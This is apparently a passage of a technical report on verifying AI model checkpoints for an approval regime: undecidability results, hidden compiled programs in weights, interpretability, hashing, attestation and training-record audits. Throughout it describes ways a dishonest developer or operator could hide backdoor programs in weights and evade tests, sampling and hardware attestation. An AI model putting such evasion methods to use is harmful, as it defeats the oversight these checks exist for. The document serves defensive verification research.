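Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs have it and others don't. One example is never outputting the word "attack". The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's construction, such as having 80 layers, which an approver can check by counting.

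The usual proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, relies on Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will print the word "attack". For any program P that prints nothing, we could write a new program that runs P and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word exactly when P halts, so checking it would show whether P halts. This would work for every P, which contradicts Turing's result.

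The same argument works for checkpoints. With enough memory and no token limit, a network in a decoding loop can run any program, and someone could compile P into its weights. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves the theorem for recurrent networks, and *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies it to any test that accepts or rejects an AI model by its outputs.

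Rice's theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem doesn't rule out answers about particular programs. Tracr's fraction program, for example, will never print "attack" because it outputs only fractions. An approver can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and refuse the requests that get that result.

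### With limited length, the question is decidable but hard

The theorem does not apply to a network with a token limit. If inputs and outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many inputs, and an approver could in principle try them all.

Removing the decoding loop does not by itself guarantee that a transformer can be checked for forbidden outputs. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a text in one pass and accept or reject it. Deciding whether such a network accepts any text at all has the same form as deciding whether any prompt produces a forbidden output. For the idealised transformers common in theoretical work, no method can decide this for every network if texts can be any length, even when precision grows only logarithmically with length. This is because a single pass can check a long computation written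 out in the input, even though it can't carry one out.

Limiting the length of the text makes the question decidable. It is then NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP, when difficulty is measured against the length limit itself. Measured against the number of digits in that limit, it is complete for NEXPTIME, a class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long. Fixed precision also makes the question decidable, because the network can then distinguish only a limited number of situations, but the question is still at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME. Theorists have proved that the hardest NEXPTIME problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas P ≠ NP is still a conjecture.

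Simpler networks have the same difficulty. In 2017 Guy Katz and co-authors proved that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, whose units set negative results to zero. The logic gates in the first section show why. A ReLU network can hold any logical formula, with one input per variable, so finding an input that makes the network output 1 means finding values that make the formula true. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations. (Katz and co-authors also had to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

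NP-completeness describes the worst case, and existing software solves many large formulas that come up in practice. This reassures an engineer checking an honest network more than it reassures an approver, because a dishonest applicant can deliberately choose a hard case.

### What verification software can do

Every year, research groups compete to verify neural networks automatically. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the task an open problem. Each tool receives a network and a precisely stated property, which it must prove or disprove with a counterexample within a time limit. A typical property is that an image classifier gives the same label to every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150 points,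 so tools do better to leave doubtful cases open.

Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The benchmarks included the small aircraft-collision networks that Katz and co-authors had worked on, with about 13,000 weights each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. Llama 70B has about 500 times as many weights as VGG-16.

Size may be a smaller obstacle than specifying what to prove. Verification of an image classifier usually covers only images close to a particular one, whereas an approver has to worry about every prompt. The software also needs an exact property to prove, and nobody knows how to write "contains no hidden program" as a condition on inputs and outputs.

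Another problem is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results. A proof about the exact network therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the network that runs on the chip. Because of rounding, the competition's organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed version of the software, but Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases could still come out differently elsewhere.

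### What a clean test result means

A ten-token prompt is very short, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, different ones. The sixteen H100 chips from the earlier example could run roughly 7 billion of them through a 70-billion-weight model in a week, so running them all would take about 10^37 weeks.

If a million randomly chosen prompts cause no problem, the approver can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million prompts of that kind would cause one. This is valuable for a public chatbot whose users' prompts resemble the test prompts. But an operator who knows the one ten-token prompt that starts a hidden program can enter it deliberately, while a random ten-token test prompt has a 1 in 10^47 chance of matching it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some altered behaviour is undetectable by any efficient test.

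Well-chosen tests can do much better than random ones. LM², for example, has a story generator compiled into Qwen3.5-0.8B. Chawla and Dhiman found that the merged model hardly differs from the original in ordinary conversation. But the story generator responds to 8,192 tokens of its own, so an approver who tried every token in the vocabulary once would have triggered it. That test takes a few hundred thousand short runs, and it would miss a program that responds only to a combination of ordinary tokens.

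### Visible signs of a compiled circuit

LM² is even easier to spot from the file, because 18.1 gigabytes is far too much for a model with 800 million weights. Most of the compiled systems described so far have visible signs of this kind, but honest models can have them too:

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| File too large for the named model | LM², at 11 times the size of its host | The developer stored the weights at higher precision, which typically doubles the size |
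| Extra layers or tokens | LM²'s 40 layers and 8,192 tokens | Developers add tokens for new languages and tools, and sometimes layers |
| Whole-number weights | LM²'s inner layers, with many weights of −1, 0 or 1 | BitNet and similar language models train with such weights to save memory |
| Mostly zeros | Loom, at 99.9% | Pruning, which removes weights that make little difference |
| Extreme values | LM² pushes the scores of story tokens down to about −1 million during ordinary text | Trained models also produce a few very large values |

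None of these signs proves that the weights contain a program, but each gives the approver a specific question to ask the applicant. A short script can count layers, zeros and distinct values in minutes, so there is little reason to skip these checks.

An approver can infer much less from the absence of these signs. A program learned in training never had them, and Lindner and colleagues pointed out that someone can remove the zeros from a compiled network by rotating its state.

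Small changes to a trained model don't show up in such statistics either. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) changed 140 of the 873 million weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 15.4% to 39.0% with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The file's size and the network's shape didn't change. Comparing the file with the original would reveal the change, but only if the approver has an original they can trust.

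### Reading programs back out of Tracr models

Researchers already know the program in a Tracr model, so they can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. Arthur Conmy and co-authors did this in 2023 with ACDC, a program that tests a network's internal connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that affect the output. It recovered the circuits of two Tracr models, one of which runs the fraction program. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Hannes Thurnherr and Kaspar Riesen trained a model to write the RASP program behind a set of weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly. More than 70% of the programs it wrote did the same thing as the originals, even if the code differed.

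These are good results, but on the easiest material, tidy weights of a kind the decompiler saw in training. An approver could run such a decompiler to catch careless use of Tracr, but a failed decompilation would mean very little.

Trained networks are harder to interpret. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) retrained about 400,000 of an image classifier's weights to recognise a single type of object out of 1,000. After repeating this 60,000 times, Atkinson trained a transformer with 400 million weights to identify the type of object from the retrained weights.

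A network's weights are hard to read partly because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, changes nothing in the output, and a layer with 4,096 units can be ordered in about 10^13,000 ways. Atkinson therefore added hundreds of reordered copies of each network to the training data. The reader's top guess was then the right object for 71.3% of new networks, and its top ten guesses included the right object for 86.2%.

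But the reader performed badly after a small change in the task. When Atkinson gave it networks trained to recognise two types of object, its top two guesses were both right only 1.4% of the time. It also still guessed better than chance on networks that Atkinson had broken by scrambling their units. This suggests that it relied partly on general statistics of the weights, not only on what the network computes. A dishonest applicant's hidden program would probably differ more from the training data than a second type of object does.

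Atkinson also notes that in all such work, the reader is larger than the network it reads. In this case, the reader had about 1,000 times as many weights. At that ratio, reading a 70-billion-weight model would require a reader with 70 trillion weights.

### GPT-6 Astra reads and repairs networks

A general-purpose language model may need no special training to read weights. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of a network that had learned to play a simple computer game. The prompt contained 17,253 numbers and some labels, and Astra could not run any code. It answered that the game was *Breakout*, with 99% confidence, and it was right. The researchers at MIT called this kind of work weight-space programming and tried it on several other tasks:

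| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 17,253 | The weights as text | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape that an image generator draws | 24,000 | The weights as text | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a controller that never got its car over a ramp | 172,000 | The weights as text and a recording of one failure | Successes rose from 0 of 256 to 1,024 of 1,024 |
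| Name the language of a small text model | 7.2 million | Python | 6 of 6 attempts correct, on three models |
| Tell which model flatters its users | 270 million | Python | Failed in all 4 attempts |
| The same, with attention patterns on texts that Astra chose | 270 million | Python | 3 of 3 correct |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics | 800 million | Python and 50 batches of test runs | MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

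The original Qwen model got stuck in repetitive reasoning so often that 93% of its answers to MATH-500 hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, and the share of answers hitting the limit fell to 33%.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive version and a repetitive one. It ran them through Qwen, averaged the internal states for each kind of text, and took the difference between the averages as the "loop direction", u. Each unit in a feed-forward block adds its own column of weights, w, to the state. The part of w that points along u pushes the model towards repetition, and Astra subtracted six times that part:

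w − 6 (u · w) u

If a column used to add 0.1 along the loop direction, it now adds 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, which pushes the model the other way. Astra applied this edit to 64 columns in each of two layers. In a control test, an edit along a random direction hardly helped.

*'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that finding this small change took 158 turns of conversation, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including almost five hours of waiting during a service outage. Each batch of test runs could contain hundreds of problems.

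Astra could also write networks from scratch. For *Breakout*, it worked out where the ball would land, designed a rule for moving the paddle there, and wrote weights that carry out the rule. Its network averaged 517.4 points over 1,000 games, while one the researchers trained for 500 million steps averaged 25.3. So someone may not need a compiler like Tracr to put a particular program in a network, at least for small programs.

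### How much the critics take away

*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that a good human researcher could have done all of this. The game networks received a grid of cells, with input channels labeled "agent", "moving objects" and so on. Goedecke used three lines of Python to turn the first layer's weights into a picture of which cells mattered. For *Breakout*, the agent's cells form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the four games from these pictures.

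*Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) gives some evidence that the task was fairly easy. A 17-gigabyte model on a laptop identified *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Pac-Man* from the same prompts, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each. It had not finished *Freeway* when Willison published the result.

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) praises the MIT team for releasing complete logs and separates the results by how much evidence supports them. The car and Qwen repairs were each tested on many cases, but each comes from a single edit. The result for naming games rests on four answers, and the result for naming shapes rests on three. Three correct choices between two models would happen by luck one time in eight. Even the Qwen result may vary between runs, because a separate run with 25 batches of tests instead of 50 reached only 14.1%.

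Maier also points out, and Takehi and colleagues acknowledge, that the edit removed an obstacle without adding mathematical ability. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, the score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Syed found that the unedited Qwen model scores 41.0% with its thinking mode turned off.

Later work shows that the repair is real but that other methods can achieve it. Syed reran the edited model and got 52.1%, counting only finished answers. Barry matched Astra's scores with an eighth as many changed weights by using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose the changes along Astra's direction. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's internal state in a chosen direction.

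To an approver, the amount of help Astra had matters more than whether a human could have done the work, since a tireless assistant with an expert's skills would still be useful. The labels narrowed down the games, and the prompt for the Qwen repair mentioned looping as a possible problem. An approver looking for an undeclared program has no labels or symptom to start from. Among the MIT experiments, the search for the flattering model comes closest to that situation, and Astra failed at it until it could watch the networks process text.

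The networks were also small. Honnibal (2026) notes in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra read raw numbers only for networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights, and needed Python for everything larger. If a weight takes about five tokens to write out, the *Breakout* network fills about 86,000 tokens. A model with 70 billion weights would fill 350 billion tokens, or 350,000 context windows of a million tokens each. With tools, nobody has to read every number, but someone still has to decide what the tools should look for.

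### Finding a program and proving that there is none

A successful search produces evidence that anyone can check. An inspector who suspects that part of a checkpoint holds a processor can work out its instructions, write a program for it and see whether the program runs. An inspector who finds 8,192 unexplained tokens has grounds to refuse a request even without knowing what the tokens do.

To prove that a checkpoint contains no hidden program, an inspector would have to account for everything in it. Even if a tool could explain 99.99% of the weights in a 70-billion-weight model, the remaining 0.01% would be 7 million weights, enough to hold Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter more than 100 times over. If the tool left 1% unexplained, that would be 700 million weights, more than all of Qwen3-0.6B.

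Explanations can also be wrong about the weights they cover. Astra's repair depended on treating a direction in the model's state as "looping", and many interpretability methods label directions this way. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. An inspector who tested the four-task direction at only one strength and found a harmless meaning would have missed the other three.

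Hewitt trained these directions on purpose, so they may be rare in ordinary models. But an approver can't assume that a dishonest applicant's model is ordinary.

### Proofs built from interpretability

An explanation is much more convincing when it supports a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and co-authors tried this on small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. Lists of four numbers between 0 and 63 give 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them is itself a proof, but this becomes impractical as lists get longer.

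Understanding the network allows a shorter proof. Suppose inspection suggests that attention gives larger numbers higher scores, and that the network then outputs the number that received the most attention. If the largest number's score is always at least 5 above the others, its share of attention is at least

1 / (1 + 3e^−5) ≈ 0.98.

The three other numbers share at most 2%. If the output weights favour the right answer by more than that 2% can offset, the network is correct on every such list. To confirm the gap of 5, a computer compares the scores for all 2,016 pairs of different numbers. The scores can also depend on the last number in the list, so the computer repeats this for each of that number's 64 possible values. That takes about 129,000 comparisons instead of 16.8 million runs, and the number of comparisons barely changes for longer lists.

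This example is tidier than a trained network. Gross and co-authors tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs and found that shorter proofs tended to guarantee less. Trained weights contain many small irregularities that no explanation covers. A short proof has to assume that all of them do as much damage as possible at once, and these worst cases add up over successive steps until the guarantee is weak.

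A weak guarantee is a serious problem for an approver. A proof that a network is right on at least 99% of lists leaves up to 168,000 lists on which the network might do anything. With ten-token prompts, the remaining 1% is 10^45 inputs. To be useful against hidden programs, a proof would have to cover every permitted input, however strange.

The method also needs an exact definition of the right answer. "Output the largest number" is exact, but there is no comparable definition for continuing a conversation. An approver might try to prove something narrower about a language model, such as that a certain group of layers adds exactly zero to ordinary text, but the proof would settle only that question about those layers.

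Compiled networks are easier to check because they come with an argument for their correctness. An applicant who declares a compiled component can hand over the program and the compiler, and the approver can recompile the program and compare the result with the submitted weights. There is no such shortcut for a trained language model, so the approver needs evidence from outside the weights, starting with where they came from.

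## Tying an approval to identified weights and their history

An approver can approve a specific checkpoint based on where it came from and how it behaved in tests, without trying to read a program out of its weights. This requires an unforgeable name for the checkpoint, proof that the chips loaded it, test results attached to that name, and a record of the training that produced the checkpoint.

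### A hash identifies the checkpoint

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called the file's hash or digest. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a small change to the file gives a very different one. For example, the hash of a file containing only the character 1 begins with 6b86b273, while the hash for the character 2 begins with d4735e3a. Slightly changing one weight in a checkpoint of 70 billion flips about half of the hash's 256 bits.

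There are about 10^77 possible SHA-256 hashes and far more possible checkpoints, so some checkpoints must share a hash. But nobody knows a practical way to find two files that do, so an operator can't make a forbidden checkpoint that passes for an approved one. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights either, so a developer can publish the hash of a secret model.

Hashing a large model takes minutes at most. _PAL*M_ (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) spent about 27 seconds on hashing for a single reply from Llama-3.1-8B, a 15-gigabyte model. At that rate, the 140 gigabytes of Llama 70B would take about four minutes. *Sentry* (2025) and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) speed this up by hashing many pieces of the model at once on the AI chips themselves.

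One way to combine the pieces is a Merkle tree. The software hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Someone who has published the root can later reveal one piece and prove that it belongs to the file. For a file of a million pieces, the proof contains about 20 hashes.

A hash identifies a network's stored weights but doesn't show what they compute. Swapping two units in a layer changes the hash but not the outputs, and the hash of a checkpoint with a hidden processor looks as random as any other. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) repeats a warning from 2004 that a program's digest only identifies the program and guarantees nothing about its behaviour.

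### How a chip proves which weights it loaded

An operator could submit the hash of the approved checkpoint and then run a different one. To rule this out, the approver needs evidence from the hardware, starting with secure boot. When the chip powers up, permanent code in the hardware checks the digital signature on the first piece of system software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software checks the next piece in the same way. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, though anyone can check it, so the chip runs only system software that the key holder has signed.

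The hardware also hashes the software as it loads, and these hashes are called measurements. In a procedure called remote attestation, the chip signs the measurements with its own secret key, and the approver compares them with the expected values. The approver can send a random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so that the operator can't reuse an old report. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the whole exchange takes about 1.2 seconds for a protected virtual machine with an Nvidia H200 chip.

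The first measurements normally cover the software but not the weights, which the software loads later. In Imamura's design for a secret language model, the hardware measures an open-source server program, which then hashes the weights and adds the hash to the signed report. The approver can trust that hash after reading the code that computes it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and attaches the result to every later reply. The approver then has to confirm that the server program can't change the weights after hashing them.

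The workload certificates that Baker and colleagues propose would cover everything the chips do, including training:

1. The operator declares whether the workload is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets hold the weights, the training data and the users' inputs.
2. The system software checks this declaration against the code and the data in the chips.
3. The chips sign a certificate that ties the results to the code, model and data that produced them.
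4. The chips count their certificates in storage that the operator can't edit. If the count is twelve and the operator hands over eleven, one is missing.

The operator has to declare where the weights are in memory because different programs store them in different places, and the chip handles weights like any other numbers. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. If Llama 70B takes up 140 GB, the remaining 500 GB could hold three more models of the same size. The server needs some of this space for working memory, so the approver can't require all of it to be empty. An operator could hash the declared model correctly while running another one from the rest of the memory. A program in the working memory, like the software that Qwenputer's driver loads, would also leave the hash unchanged.

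Baker and colleagues list checking these declarations as an unsolved problem when the operator is trying to disguise the code or data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests saving a copy of the chip's code along with the declared locations, so inspectors can later work out where the code actually kept the weights. A stricter option is to run only code checked and signed by a server the inspectors trust.

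All of this fails if the operator gets a chip's secret key, because the operator can then sign any report. Imamura cites the TEE.fail attack, in which researchers extracted signing keys by tapping the connection between processor and memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Baker and colleagues note that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024.

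Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the machines, but an operator that owns its data centre has full physical access to the machines there. Shavit proposes inspecting randomly chosen chips, since most hardware attacks leave damage. Tapping a memory connection might not damage the chip, so inspectors would probably need seals or cameras on the servers too.

Many older AI chips can't produce signed reports. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the model's state in a protected ordinary processor, sends the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected AI chip, and has the processor recompute random samples of the results.

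### Test results attached to the hash

Once the weights have a verifiable identifier, the approver can attach test results to it. In Imamura's scheme, a public testing program runs on protected hardware and receives the secret weights. The program hashes the weights, runs the tests, and outputs a signed report with the hash, the test settings and the results. Later, the chips that serve the model attest to the hash of the weights they loaded. If the two hashes match, the approver knows that the results belong to the running model, without seeing the weights.

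Imamura built this only for Python code and designed, but did not build, a version for language models. Chantasantitam and colleagues built one using an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100. When they tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 fields, hashing and signing added 2.5% to the running time. The overhead rose to 11% when the questions stayed on an unprotected disk, because the system then had to hash each question while reading it.

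A signed report proves that a test took place, but Imamura points out that a developer can run many tests and disclose only the favourable ones. If a model passes a noisy test one time in ten, it has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The approver should therefore choose the tests, their settings and the number of attempts in advance. The program that runs the tests could also count layers, zeros and unexplained tokens, so that the approver gets these checks even if the weights are secret. A good score still can't rule out a program in the weights that only an untested prompt would start.

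### Why added weights are hard to explain in a training record

Tests may miss a compiled processor that someone has added to a trained model. An approver can make it harder to hide by also asking for a training history. The developer must then supply checkpoints from the random starting weights to the finished file, each produced from the one before by ordinary training steps. Gradient descent on ordinary text is very unlikely to produce a compiled processor, so the checkpoints would have to include a change that the declared code and data can't reproduce.

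Shavit's design ties this record to the chips. At random times, each chip pauses, hashes the weights in its memory and saves the hash. The developer keeps a transcript of the run with its settings, random seed, ordered training data and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors match the chips' hashes to the transcript, then choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, they load the earlier checkpoint, repeat the declared training steps and compare the result with the later checkpoint.

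Inspectors can repeat short segments of the training run, over which numerical differences stay small enough for the weights to be compared. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and the differences would grow until the two sets of weights no longer matched. They arise because chips round their results and don't always add numbers in the same order. In bfloat16, where 257 rounds to 256, (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0 but (256 − 256) + 1 gives 1.

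The chance of catching a false record depends on how much of it is false. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and inspectors re-run k segments at random, they find at least one false segment with probability of at least

1 − (1 − s)^k,

as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, explain. With s at 10%, 44 segments give a 99% chance of detection, and with s at 1%, 459 are enough. The developer must publish a Merkle root of the checkpoints before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, the developer could prepare only the segments that the inspectors will check.

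But someone who inserts a program by hand needs only one false segment. If the record has 10,000 segments, re-running 459 of them would find it less than 5% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore combine sampling with tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment, such as a check for sudden jumps in the weights. This check comes from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). A developer could avoid a jump by spreading the insertion over 1,000 segments, but then a tenth of the record would be false, and re-running 44 segments would probably expose it.

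A small program might still go undetected. Percepta's interpreter has about a millionth as many weights as Llama 70B, so adding it might barely affect the total change in the weights. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) warn in *OVIG* that a single overall number can hide a change to a few weights. They re-run segments and compare the gradients, which show how training would change each weight, and examine the whole range of differences instead of one total.

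A developer could also start the record from weights that already contain the program. Shavit would rule this out by requiring developers to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public random number generator. A 64-bit seed allows about 10^19 starting points, far too few for one of them to contain a chosen processor by chance.

### How well these checks work so far

Su and colleagues tested their method on language, image and diffusion models, in a setting where a customer pays another company to fine-tune a model. The simulated cheating included skipping data, reusing old updates and calculating at lower precision. In the hardest case, the attacker knew the rules and nudged the training towards chosen wrong answers while keeping general test scores almost unchanged. The method caught every attack they tried, while each of three earlier methods failed at least once. Su and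 colleagues' method added 14.3% to the computation.

With fixed training settings, the method also rejected up to 0.5% of honest segments. At that rate, an honest developer who has 100 segments checked has a 39% chance of failing at least one check, if failures are independent. A single mismatch is therefore a reason to re-run more segments before deciding whether to refuse the request.

Nguyen and colleagues worked with much smaller networks, of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and combined re-running with software that looks for unusual statistics in the gradients that the developer reports. The software caught strong tampering, but none of the statistical detectors they tested could recognise invented runs that copied statistics from real ones, whereas re-running segments could. The statistical check also requires the verifier to train a reference model, so verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times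 as much computation as one retraining, which is far too much for a large model.

Undeclared data is harder to deal with. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer who first trains on private data and then presents the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the declared data. The seed requirement prevents this. Models also temporarily fit their most recent training data especially well, which Choi and colleagues use to test whether a checkpoint was just trained on the declared data. Inspectors need a copy of the data for this test, so it doesn't directly reveal material the developer left out.

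In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training for leading models, the model generates much of its own training data during the run, so the developer can't commit to that data in advance. Shavit leaves this problem open.

Even a complete and truthful record would not rule out a program learned in training, like the MicroPy interpreter.

### Secrecy, fine-tuning, quantized copies and old models

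Developers won't want to reveal their weights, data and training methods. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors at first receive only hashes. The developer then loads the real transcript into a trusted cluster, a group of chips with no outside connection, and only the results of the checks leave the cluster. Baker and colleagues would have the inspectors supply and secure the chips, while the developer controls what leaves the room. They also mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined ran confidential safety tests on protected hardware.

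Frequent fine-tuning is a more routine difficulty, since every update produces a new hash. The approver doesn't have to start again each time, because protected hardware can sign a record that a declared fine-tuning run turned the approved checkpoint into the new one. Chantasantitam and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B. The run took about four and a half hours, and the hashing and signing added 0.2% to that time, or 1.4% with the data on disk. The record doesn't show whether the fine-tuning was harmless, so the approver still has to review the new data and repeat the tests.

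The same kind of record can work for adapters. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, a single hash covers the base model and its adapter. Software that switches between 50 adapters would need 50 approved hashes. Storing the hashes is easy, but testing 50 combinations could be a lot of work.

Operators also run quantized copies, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, Llama 70B shrinks from 140 to about 35 gigabytes, and its hash bears no visible relation to the original's. If the rounding method is deterministic, inspectors can repeat it on the approved checkpoint and compare hashes. Otherwise they can rely on a signed record of the rounding, which Chantasantitam and colleagues produced for Llama-3.1-8B in under 14 minutes. Rounding can change a model's answers, so the approver should test the copy that will run.

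Old models often have no usable records, and nobody can add signed measurements to a run that finished years ago. This matters less under a rule like the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which allows existing large models and bans new ones. Inspectors could list the hashes of existing models on the day the agreement takes effect, and any checkpoint not on the list would need a history. For public models, the list would also expose altered copies, such as Qwenputer presented as the original Qwen3.5-4B. The list is weaker for secret models, because a developer could add a program just before registering the file. The approver could then rely only on tests, inspection of the weights and the word of people who worked on the model.

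### Weights fixed in silicon

In the extreme case, the weights are built into the chip, so nobody can load different ones. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for such hardware for GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. The design is meant to save energy, because ordinary chips spend much of their power fetching weights from memory.

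The main obstacle is the cost of photomasks, the patterned plates that manufacturers use to print circuits onto silicon. Building a separate small multiplier for every weight would take more than 200 different sets of masks and cost over $6 billion. Liu and colleagues avoid this by storing the weights in the wiring. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so the chip can add up all the inputs that share a weight value and multiply each sum once. For example, with the inputs 2, 1, 4 and 3 and the weights 3, 5, 3 and 5, multiplying each pair gives 6 + 5 + 12 + 15 = 38, and grouping them gives 3 × (2 + 4) + 5 × (1 + 3) = 38. Only the wires connecting inputs to groups have to change from one model to another.

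The full design has 16 chips that share most of their masks, including all the most expensive ones. Liu and colleagues estimate one-time costs of $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later change of weights. They calculated the design's performance from the circuit layout and did not build the chips.

Such a chip would make it much easier to prove which weights are running. Inspectors could check the weights by comparing the wiring of a few sample chips with the approved design, without having to trust secure boot or a secret key. But monthly updates would cost about $530 million a year, so a developer would have to give up frequent fine-tuning. Any program hidden in the weights would also be permanent, and it would run faster at the design's estimated speed of about 250,000 tokens per second. Users could still supply programs in their prompts.

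### What exists in December 2026

| Scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| Hashing checkpoints | In everyday use |
| Secure boot and signed measurements on AI chips | On the market, with known weaknesses |
| Signed records of fine-tuning, quantization and tests | Prototype with one H100, on models of up to 8 billion weights |
| Re-running samples of fine-tuning | Prototype |
| Re-running samples of a whole training run | Prototypes, on networks far smaller than the leading models |
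| Workload certificates | A limited open-source version exists; the complete version is a design |
| Chip snapshots matched to training transcripts | Design |
| GPT-oss 120B fixed in silicon | Design |

The largest technical gap is training across many machines, which is how developers produce all the leading models. Chantasantitam and colleagues expect that each machine could sign for its own share of the data, but leave open what happens if some machines are dishonest.

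Existing chips may also turn out to be too insecure for rival states to rely on. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Replacing that many with H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

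## Checking the run while it happens and afterwards

A chip's signed report shows which weights it loaded, but an operator who has extracted the chip's key can forge one. An approver can also check the run itself by repeating some of the work, asking for a mathematical proof of it, measuring what the chips use, or limiting what the software can do. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes how such checks could be combined to establish that chips run only inference from permitted models. Lui warns against relying on this approach alone and points out that verifying training, though technically harder, would let some training continue under an agreement.

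### Repeating a random sample of the work

For re-execution, the operator records every input and output, along with the settings and random seed used to pick tokens. The operator publishes a hash of these records before the approver chooses k of them at random. A machine that the approver trusts then reruns the chosen inputs with the declared weights and compares the outputs with the recorded ones.

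As with training segments, if the operator altered a fraction f of the passes, k random samples miss them all with probability

(1 − f)^k.

The same formula works if the approver samples whole replies.

| Fraction altered | Sample needed for a 95% chance of detection | Chance that a sample of 3,200 misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 299 | About 1 in 10^14 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4% |
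| 0.01% | 29,956 | 73% |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 99.7% |

Checking a large service takes no more computation than checking a small one, as long as the total number of passes is much larger than the sample. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates the computation needed for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, a prompt and its reply average about 6,000 tokens in total. Repeating 3,200 of these exchanges takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, or a little over an hour on one H100 at full speed. Repeating OpenRouter's daily traffic would take about 100,000 times as much computation.

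Checking a token also takes less time than generating it. The trusted machine already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens in parallel. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), this is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating them.

However, sampling limits only the share of work that can be altered undetected, and a small share can still be a large amount. OpenRouter handles about 2 trillion tokens a day, and 0.01% of that is 200 million tokens. A daily sample of 3,200 tokens would probably miss an alteration of that size on any one day, but the chance of missing it ten days in a row would be 4%.

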